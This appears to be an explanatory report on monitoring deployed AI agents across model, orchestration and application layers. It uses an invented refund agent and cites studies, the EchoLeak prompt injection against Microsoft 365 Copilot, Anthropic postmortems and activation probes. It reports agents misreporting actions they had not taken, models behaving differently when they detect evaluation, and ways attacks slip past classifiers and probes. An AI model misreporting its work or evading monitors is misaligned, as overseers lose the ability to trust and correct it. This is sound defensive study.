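# Monitoring risk signals in deployed AI agents at the model, orchestration and application layers

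## What an AI agent consists of and what it means to monitor one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions toward a goal. A language model alone takes in and produces text, so it can draft a letter but not send it. The software calls the model repeatedly, saves information between calls, and carries out the actions the model requests. Companies now use agents to write code, search files, answer customers and move money. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does while in use and examining the records for signs that something has gone wrong or soon will.

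### One run of a refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. All figures about the retailer are invented. The agent completes 20,000 runs a day, where a run is one attempt at one task, from request to final result.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent's software starts a run, gives it an identifier and assembles the model's input: the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the email, and a list of the available tools with short descriptions.

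The model returns a few lines of reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to use a program. This call names the order look-up and contains the order number from the email. The model has only produced text in an agreed format and has no connection to the order database. The software recognises the format, queries the database, adds the result (delivered four days ago, price €48) to the earlier text and calls the model a second time.

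On the second call the model writes a question for another agent, which assesses fraud and has its own model, instructions and tools. The software delivers the question and brings back the reply: two refunds in three years, low risk. On the third call the model requests a refund of €48. The software passes the request to the payment system, which takes the money from the retailer's account and returns a transaction number. On the fourth call the model writes a reply to the customer, which the software sends before it closes the run.

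This run includes four model calls and three tool calls, if the question to the fraud agent counts as a tool call. At 20,000 such runs a day, that is 80,000 model calls and 60,000 tool calls, not counting anything the fraud agent does. A trace is the ordered record of all the steps in one run, linked by their common identifier.

### Three layers and their records

The €48 refund left records at three layers. The model layer consists of the language model and its inputs, outputs, written reasoning, token probabilities and internal activations. Tokens are the word fragments from which a model builds text, and the model computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside the network. For the refund, the record at this layer consists of the third call's input and output text and, if they were stored, the probabilities the model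 computed when it wrote "48".

The orchestration layer is the software that calls the model repeatedly, manages memory, carries out tool calls and passes work between agents. It produces the trace, which shows the order of the steps, the contents and results of each tool call, how long each step took, any errors and retries, and the exchange with the fraud agent.

The application layer is the product and the business systems in which the agent acts: accounts, payments, files, permissions and users. When the agent pays a refund, the records at this layer are an entry in the payment ledger, an order with the status "refunded", the permission that allowed the payment and perhaps, a week later, a second email from the customer. Most of these records would be the same if a human clerk had paid the refund.

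The three-layer division is a convention. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) instead uses seven layers in MAESTRO, a scheme for threat modelling, the practice of going through a system part by part and listing what could attack or break each one. Its layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem", where agents meet business applications and users. Foundation models correspond to the model layer, agent frameworks to the orchestration layer, and the ecosystem to the application layer. The other four belong in a list of threats because an attacker can break into a server or tamper with the monitoring tools without touching the model, but they are less useful for working out which record shows which sign of risk. A later version, the Cloud Security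 Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), has ten layers in three domains.

The system prompt and its edit history are hard to assign to a single layer. The retailer writes the prompt, the software stores it, and the model receives it at every call. The prompt belongs to the model layer because it is part of the model's input and nobody can make sense of the output without it. The history of edits to the stored file belongs to the orchestration layer, with the software's other settings.

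The agent's stored memory is the other case. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on customers between runs. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, map a whole agent platform onto the seven MAESTRO layers, and they put the long-term memory store under data operations, apart from the orchestration code. In a three-layer division the memory goes to the orchestration layer, because the software writes, searches and deletes the notes, and they persist while no model is running. Once the software copies a note into the text for the model, the copy is model input as well. A false note can therefore lie in the store for weeks and appear at the model layer only in the runs that happen to retrieve it. (The order database is a different matter. The rest of the business uses it too, so it belongs to the application layer.)

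### How many agents can act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, divides tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. The order look-up is a perception tool because it only reads data, and the refund tool is an action tool. The channel to the fraud agent is also an action tool, because the study classes interaction with other agents as action.

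According to the study, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, repeat the figure as one about tools "that agents use", but a download does not show that an agent used the tool.

Stein looked at public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Developers publish these tools in bundles called MCP servers. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by type, and human experts who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. Only 3,854 of the servers could be matched to download figures, which count installations but don't measure which tools agents then called or how often. The calculation also credits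 every installation with one use of each tool on the server, so popular servers with many tools count heavily. Stein grants that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out. Action tools make up 36% of published tools before weighting by downloads.

The direction of the trend seems more reliable than the percentages. A caption in the UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives a different starting figure of 24%. For servers that registered companies publish, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Servers with payment functions increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the rise came mainly from software for operating browsers and whole computers, and 90% of downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work. The data would also not include a refund tool that a retailer built for its own use. The study therefore supports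 the claim that developers are equipping more agents to act, but it does not establish that 65% of what agents do is action.

The shift toward browser and computer control can also change which layer holds the evidence of an agent's actions. A call to the refund tool contains an order number and an amount, so the trace shows what the agent tried to do. If the agent paid the same refund through a web page, the trace might consist of clicks and keystrokes, and the clear evidence that money had moved would be in the payment ledger.

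### Monitoring, testing and guardrails

Rao, Keller and colleagues define monitoring broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Their definition covers any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system in at least partial working operation, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It is limited to measurements of the system itself and the components it directly interacts with, so it excludes Stein's survey of downloads. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* quotes the software vendor ZBrain's definition of agent monitoring: "systematically tracking and analyzing an agent's behavior, outputs, and impact". Behavior, outputs and impact correspond roughly to the orchestration, model and application layers,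 respectively.

Monitoring can reveal faults that testing before release misses. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 2,000 old emails, in a copy of its systems where no money moves. A fault that occurs independently in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average has about an 82% chance of never appearing in that test (0.9999 to the power of 2,000). In service, at 20,000 runs a day, it would appear about twice a day. This assumes that the old emails resemble the new ones. Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests miss much of the variety of real use, and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. The same test methods can also be used after release. If the retailer reran its 2,000 emails on the live agent every week, that would be monitoring under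 NIST's definition.

A guardrail is a rule or classifier that checks a request before it is executed and can block it. For example, the retailer's software might refuse any refund above €200 until an employee approves it. A monitor, which may be a rule, a statistical test, a classifier or a second model, reads signals and raises alerts. A signal is any recorded observation whose value changes the probability that harm has occurred or will occur. A classifier can serve as both monitor and guardrail if its alert automatically suspends the run.

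Some people would rather constrain agents by design than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that constraints assume somebody can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody can predict. This is partly true. The €200 limit would not stop fifty refunds of €48 to one customer, which a daily count of refunds per customer would reveal. But somebody has to think of that count too, or at least keep the records needed to compute it later.

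Guardrails also produce signals. If the €200 rule normally stops ten requests a day and stops ninety one morning, something has changed in the customers, the agent or the prices. The daily count, tracked against a threshold, would be a simple key risk indicator.

### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by its purpose. They began in April 2025 with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, which they developed partly by asking three language models to classify the abstracts. In April and May they held three online workshops, one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside specialists (26) and a large one (157). They report over 250 participants in total, but these figures add up to 216. At the large workshop, attendees proposed their own categories before seeing the draft, and then criticised it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts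 from the literature by theme. The review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

The table lists the resulting categories. The last two columns apply these categories to the invented refund agent, using examples and layers that are not from NIST.

| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the shop's policy | Application |
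| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? | Failed order look-ups, time per run | Orchestration |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Customers who write again after the agent's reply | Application |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Emails with text that the model takes for an instruction (prompt injection) | Model and orchestration |
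| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and directives? | Refunds later than the legal deadline | Application |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Refusals that fall more heavily on one group of customers | Application, over many runs |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because ordinary software monitoring concentrates on the second. Microsoft warns in its guidance on observability for AI systems that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of quality. The refund agent could answer every email within seconds and without technical errors, but still pay the wrong people.

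The categories are based on what practitioners said and wrote, and the counts are of statements. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues read the first difference as a possible sign that research has neglected human factors. Operational monitoring drew fewer statements in both, although it was the category in which attendees and papers raised the problem of logs fragmented across distributed infrastructure. The exercise did not measure whether any particular monitor works. The attendees were unsure what such a monitor should look at, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

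## Why each layer shows different signs of risk

Deciding what to monitor starts with knowing which record a given fault can show up in. The case for watching all three layers is a short argument:

1. Each layer records different events.
2. Information gets lost between layers. The model's record lacks the real effects of an action, and the application's record lacks the reasons for it.
3. A fault can therefore begin in one layer, become visible in a second and do harm in a third.

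Some faults can be detected from a single record. If the refund agent reads a price of €48 and then requests a refund of €480, the trace contains both numbers.

### What each record leaves out

When the refund agent's model requests a payment of €48, its output doesn't show whether the payment then succeeds, fails or goes to the wrong person. The ledger records what happened to the payment, but the entry is the same whether the model read the customer's email correctly or followed an instruction someone had planted in it.

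*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch a "semantic gap". Tools that log prompts and tool calls show what the agent intended to do, but one command can start further programs that these tools never log. Tools that log operating system activity show every file and connection, but not the request behind them. The AgentSight tool records both kinds of activity from outside the agent and matches them using three clues: which process started which, whether an action followed a model response within a fraction of a second, and whether a file name or address in the response appears in the action. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

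A small example from Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, gives an idea of how much a trace can omit. An agent was checking a bibliography for invented entries and ran a piece of code, which the trace recorded as a single action. The operating system's record shows that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles. This was harmless, but code that contacted some other service could also have left just one action in the trace. (In the three-layer division the operating system's record belongs mostly to the application layer, because it lists the files and outside services that the run touched.)

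It can be just as hard to tell from an action's effects why the agent took it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a job to a computer's schedule. The change is "benign or malicious only relative to the request that prompted it", and the job may start hours after the run has ended, in a process that the agent never launched. Matching events by how close in time they occur would miss the link between the job and the request. The AgentLoupe system instead labels each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any process that later opens the file. This made three tasks take between 4.5% and 8% longer. The evidence that the labels lead back to the right request comes from two staged cases, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

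### Origin, appearance and harm

The origin of a fault is the earliest error without which the harm would not have happened. Its appearance is the first sign of it in any record, whether or not anyone is looking. The harm occurs when somebody loses money, data or something else of value. Each of the three occurs at a particular time and in a particular layer.

Suppose a fault starts in the orchestration layer, when the retailer's software saves a note, "parcel lost, refund without return", under the wrong customer. Three weeks later, this customer emails to ask for a refund on a kettle that she doesn't like. The software copies the note into the model's input, and the fault appears at the model layer, where the model's written reasoning refers to a lost parcel that isn't in her email. The harm occurs in the application layer, when the payment system refunds €48 for a kettle that the customer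 keeps, and the ledger entry looks like any other refund for a lost parcel.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail in this way without producing an error message at the point of failure.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step in a transcript whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such a step may be one among dozens or hundreds. But a mistake step is by definition part of the failed run. The misfiled note comes from a different run, so a search for the mistake step would miss the origin and could at best find the step where the model relied on the note.

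When agents use each other's output, a problem can appear further from where it started. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that in a bank, an error in one agent can pass unnoticed to others several hand-overs away, where no test of a single agent would find it. It also argues that an agent's reasoning can change while its outputs stay the same, so monitoring outputs alone would miss the change. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence is a simulation with 17 agents. The simulation shows that the paper's rule for blocking dependent agents works as designed. It does not measure how often such errors spread in real banks.

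### When another record helps

Let H be 1 if a run does harm and 0 if it does not, and let M, O and A stand for the contents of the model, orchestration and application records. The application record adds something about the harm only if

I(H; A | M, O) > 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The semicolon separates the two things, here the harm and the application record. The vertical bar means "given", so M and O are records that the monitor already has. Written out, the quantity is a difference between two uncertainties:

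I(H; A | M, O) = U(H | M, O) − U(H | M, O, A)

U is Shannon's entropy, measured in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if A does not change the probability of harm once M and O are known, for instance because the payment tool copies every relevant ledger field into the trace. The same condition applies to M and O, with the letters exchanged.

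The condition doesn't account for the cost of collecting a record, which may not be worth it if the record adds only a little information. A retailer also needs confirmed cases of harm to estimate how much information a record adds.

### Ten thousand refunds

In an example with invented figures, the retailer issues 10,000 refunds. Each refund tool call contains an order number and an amount, and the payment system looks up the destination account in the customer's profile. In 500 cases, that account has changed since the purchase. In 480 of these, the customer asked for the change in their email. In the other 20, nobody asked, and the money went to the wrong person because the customer database had mixed up two profiles.

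| Alert rule | Record needed | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account changed | Application | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| No request for a change | Model | 9,520 | 20 | about 0.2% |
| Account changed and no request | Both | 20 | 20 | 100% |

All three rules catch all 20 bad payments, but they differ in how many good payments someone has to check. The emails alone are nearly useless because hardly anyone asks for a change of account, so a missing request is normal.

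The same result can be expressed in bits. Before anyone reads a record, the uncertainty about harm is 0.0208 bits per refund. Reading only the emails removes 0.0001 bits, reading only the account record removes 0.0087, and reading both removes all of it. The account record therefore removes 0.0207 bits for a monitor that already has the emails, more than twice what it removes alone. The orchestration record adds nothing in this example because the tool call has no account number in it.

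The score is perfect partly because of how the example defines harm. A real monitor would need a classifier to find the requests in the emails. If the classifier missed 5% of the 480 genuine requests, the monitor would raise 24 false alerts in addition to the 20 correct ones, and only 45% of its alerts would be correct. Requests made by telephone would lower that share further. Joining the records also requires an identifier that both contain, such as the order number in this example or the run identifiers that tracing standards define.

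### The 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. It had a flaw that let an outsider obtain private data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe the flaw as a prompt injection through the text of the email (*EchoLeak*). INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3, or critical (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). According to Willison, the security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (*11th June 2025*, 2025).

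Willison names three conditions that make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Evidence of these conditions appears in different records. The attacker's text is in the model's input, where the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for such text. The orchestration record could show that the software combined an outside email with internal files to answer one question, but this also happens whenever an employee asks for a summary of correspondence with a supplier. In the application record, access to the files could look normal, because Copilot works within permission rules and the employee was entitled to read them. An outgoing connection to an unfamiliar address would be more suspicious, though many legitimate web addresses are unfamiliar too.

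TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes researchers who say that an email from someone without privileges should not be able to relate to privileged data. To check this, a monitor must track where each piece of text came from, which data the model used with it, and where the result went. The problem arguably began when the model misjudged the email, and the harm would have been the loss of data at the application layer.

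This account is a reconstruction from the design. Aim Labs found the flaw through research, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none" in an assessment from 14 June 2025, so there are no logs from a known theft to check which record would have shown it first. Nobody has shown that a monitor with joined records would have caught an attack without raising so many false alerts that the real one was missed.

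### Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which made the models' answers worse in August and September 2025. A company that uses Claude in its own agent sees only the text these systems return, so for that company they are part of the model layer.

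From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine load-balancing change that raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Separately, a misconfiguration on 25 August led some servers to give high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A code change the same week exposed a compiler fault that could remove the most probable token from consideration.

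Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load change. Linking the problem to its cause required someone to compare the complaints with the log of changes.

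A record of token probabilities might not have helped detect the Thai characters, because the fault gave the wrong tokens a high probability and an obvious rule is to flag tokens with a low one. A simple check for unexpected characters in the output would probably have done better, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process.

In spring 2026 users again reported that Claude Code had got worse. This time, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the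 length of answers, and a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The causes differed from those in 2025, but the complaints again looked like inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic could not determine from them alone which layer to repair. The traces were more informative. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but it closely matches the symptoms she reported.

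### Is it enough to measure outcomes?

Outcome measures seldom cover the whole outcome, so the application record alone may miss some harm. If that record were enough to determine whether harm occurred, the model and orchestration records would add no information about it, and the retailer could count its losses afterwards without them.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. They had GPT-5 check whether what each agent read, did and told the customer followed the company's rules. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained a violation. Some agents misstated the policy, and some claimed to have done things they had not. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about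 94% to 95% of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score.

Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16, the agent did something unrelated to the task, and in 15 it reached the result without some or all of the guidance developers had supplied.

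These figures count breaches, many of which do no damage. For example, one of the unrelated activities was a web search that the task did not call for. Cao and colleagues also treat every violation as equally disqualifying, so their percentages are a poor estimate of harm. One could fairly argue that a misinformed customer is also a bad outcome and that the retailer should measure it. To do so, the retailer would have to compare the agent's message with the data the agent had read, which requires the model's record or the trace.

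Outcomes also arrive late. Anthropic's user complaints were a measure of outcomes, and a month passed between the first fault and its repair.

### Could one strong model read the whole trace?

The division into layers matters even if a capable model reads everything the agent did and judges it as a whole, as OpenAI's whole-trace monitor does, because the model can judge only what the trace contains. By the data-processing inequality, any report R that a reader produces from M and O alone carries no more information about H than M and O do, or I(H; R) ≤ I(H; M, O). In the example of the 10,000 refunds, the trace has no account numbers, so even the best possible reader could not pick out the 20 bad refunds from the 9,520 without a request.

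Current methods for reading traces also have trouble with the information that a trace does contain. *FALAT* (2026) reports a method that finds the decisive step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated failed runs in the Who&When benchmark and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best combination of methods names the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. These tests use runs already known to have failed, so they measure how well a method finds the origin of a failure and give little evidence of how well a model can spot a bad run among thousands of good ones. Better models may well raise the scores, but they cannot supply information missing from the trace, such as an account number.

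The retailer could also give the reader the ledger and the operating system's records. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both do something similar, using a second model to read the joined records. This design is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which records to collect, how to join them and how much to pass on. Passing on more does not always help. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, filtering out irrelevant steps before GPT-5 read the rest raised its accuracy by 17.9 percentage points in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and by 13.6 points in identifying the step.

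## Signals from the model: uncertainty, classifier scores, activations and written reasoning

The model writes its refund request before the software pays the refund, so a signal at the model layer can arrive in time to stop the payment. A monitor can measure how uncertain the model was, have a classifier rate the text, examine the model's activations or read its written reasoning. Repeated tests can also show whether the model has changed. Some of these signals are available only to the company that runs the model.

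### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product shrinks with every extra token, so a common score is the average logarithm, which *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) writes as

ℓ = (1/L) Σ log p(zₜ | z₍<t₎, x)

Here x is the input, L is the number of tokens in the output, zₜ is the token at position t, and z₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. A score near zero means the model gave a high probability to nearly every output token.

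The average log-probability can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose the refund agent writes a tool call of 20 tokens. The format determines 19 of them, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. It gives the remaining token, the refund amount, a probability of 0.5. The average log-probability is −0.044, equivalent to about 0.96 per token, so the call looks confident even though the model was close to choosing another amount. A monitor for payments should score the amount separately.

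A high probability doesn't mean that the agent did its task well, because a model can assign a high probability to a fluent but false sentence. A low probability may only reflect the choice of words. For example, probability is split between "I have refunded €48" and "€48 is on its way to you", which lowers the probability of each even though both mean the same thing to the customer.

### Semantic entropy

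To separate meaning from wording, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question and group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. The score measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, only the counts matter:

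H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a customer's kettle arrived without its lid, and the retailer samples ten answers to the question of what the shop owes her. Seven say €48, two say €12 for a new lid, and one says nothing. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

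High semantic entropy suggests what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, a wrong answer that is also arbitrary because another random draw would have produced a different one. They tested the method on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those tests used models that are now old, such as LLaMA 2. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77 for semantic entropy on the newer Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B.

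The method also applies to tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) samples ten calls and groups them by whether their arguments match, which is easier than deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The refund agent's software would have to do this before carrying out any of the ten calls. Grouping can still go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the method separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year, and so indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any. Similarly, "48" and "48.00" would form two groups unless the software converted them to one format.

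### Confident errors

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers, so an error that the model repeats every time scores 0. Ma and colleagues separately analyzed questions on which all the sampled answers agreed. In some datasets, close to half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such questions, no better than guessing, because they all receive the same score. Ma and colleagues' alternative uses logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, and reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on these questions. That is better than guessing but too weak to decide much on its own.

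Semantic entropy is also a weak signal for errors that reflect common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that it had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models also make many errors with high certainty on questions where they have the correct knowledge.

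Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, also affects how certain its answers look. When *HACK* (2025) lowered it from 1 to 0.5 on Mistral models, even more of the false answers looked certain. A company that runs its agent at a low temperature for consistency would therefore see little disagreement between samples, whether or not the answers are right, and may want to use a higher temperature when sampling for its monitor.

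Manipulation can also leave the score low. If someone plants a line in the customer's email falsely stating that the shop owes €480, the model may request €480 in all ten samples, because they all start from the same corrupted input. Agreement among the samples cannot reveal that the input is corrupted. The misfiled note about a lost parcel would have the same effect.

A refusal can also get a low score. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer, and that the signal is reversed on requests for citations. The paper's thresholds come from a test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a company whose emails have a different mix would need to recalibrate them.

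Long runs are also hard to monitor because most uncertainty methods score a single answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. *TRACER* (2026) reports that token confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that failures in long runs were associated with repetition and lack of progress across steps, which a monitor has to look for in the trace. *Last Step Matters* (2026) claims in its subtitle that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in such runs.

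For the refund agent, semantic entropy would be most useful where the shop's policy is ambiguous, as with the missing lid. It would be a poor defence against fraud.

### Classifiers and refusal rates

A classifier scores text for some category, such as requests for help with a weapon. Providers run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, mainly to guard against misuse. A classifier trained for that purpose would not flag a request to refund €480, so a deployer needs its own categories. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system of the same name that derives a list of risks from a description of the intended use. A person can correct the list, and a small model then checks prompts and responses for those risks.

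Some outputs can't be judged without the input. "Refund €480" is correct if the customer bought ten kettles. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic design that addresses this by checking each piece of the output together with the input that led to it. People paid to find weaknesses found serious ones at roughly half the rate they did with separate input and output classifiers, but the design cost about 50% more to run. Later versions cut that cost sharply.

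The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines, either because the model writes a refusal or because a classifier blocks the exchange. Refusals and blocks are worth counting separately, since a new model version would affect the refusals and a new classifier threshold would affect the blocks. A fall in the rate deserves as much attention as a rise, because the model may have begun to accept requests it should decline.

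*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran a later Anthropic system in "shadow" mode, where it scored live requests without blocking any, and it flagged 0.05% of them.

The paper presents the drop in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as a large improvement, but its own comparison of four systems shows a smaller one. The previous generation flagged 0.073% of requests, and two intermediate designs flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final system. The final system's clearest gains were in cost and resistance to attack. None of these figures shows how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so they are little help in judging precision. At the retailer's 80,000 model calls a day, a rate of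 0.05% would mean 40 flagged calls, and someone would have to read them to find out how many were harmful.

### Activation probes

For each token, every layer of the network produces several thousand activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers instead of on the text. The simplest is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as one of their baselines:

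score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

The list xⱼ holds the activations for token j at one chosen layer, and n is the number of tokens. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and w·xⱼ is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers collect texts that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

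Averaging works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains a harmful request of 10 consecutive tokens that score 8 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.91. With b at zero, the probe returns 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the text pass. A probe that averaged over every stretch of 10 tokens and kept the highest average would get 8 instead.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives some of their results and includes one language model used as a classifier for comparison.

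| Method | Missed attacks in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| One probe that uses the highest-scoring single tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

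The third probe misses no attack in a long input because it flags nearly every long input. The selected probe uses a weighted average within each window, with weights that depend on the activations, and it avoids both extremes. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns. The problem with long inputs is likely to be common in agents, because their software adds each tool result to the input for the next call.

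The study's findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini alongside other defences. Its results support such a combination. When the selected probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. Cunningham and colleagues use the same arrangement, with a linear probe that checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Both studies concern people who misuse a model, and neither tested whether a probe can detect an agent that is about to pay the wrong person.

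#### A probe that follows the answer as it grows

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, built a probe that produces a new risk score for every token the model writes, so that software can stop an answer halfway. They work at Alibaba and later renamed the system *PlugGuard*. It compresses the activations for each token into a short list of features and keeps a running state, s, which serves as its memory of the risk so far. At the centre of the design is the update

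s′ₜ = (1 − zₜ) sₜ₋₁ + zₜ ŝₜ

where ŝₜ is a proposed new state, based on the current token and the old state, and zₜ lies between 0 and 1. If zₜ is near 1, the new evidence replaces the old. If it is near 0, the memory stays almost as it was. The probe learns from examples how to set zₜ. A small further step extends the latest change slightly in the same direction, to anticipate rising risk, and a final layer converts the state into a score.

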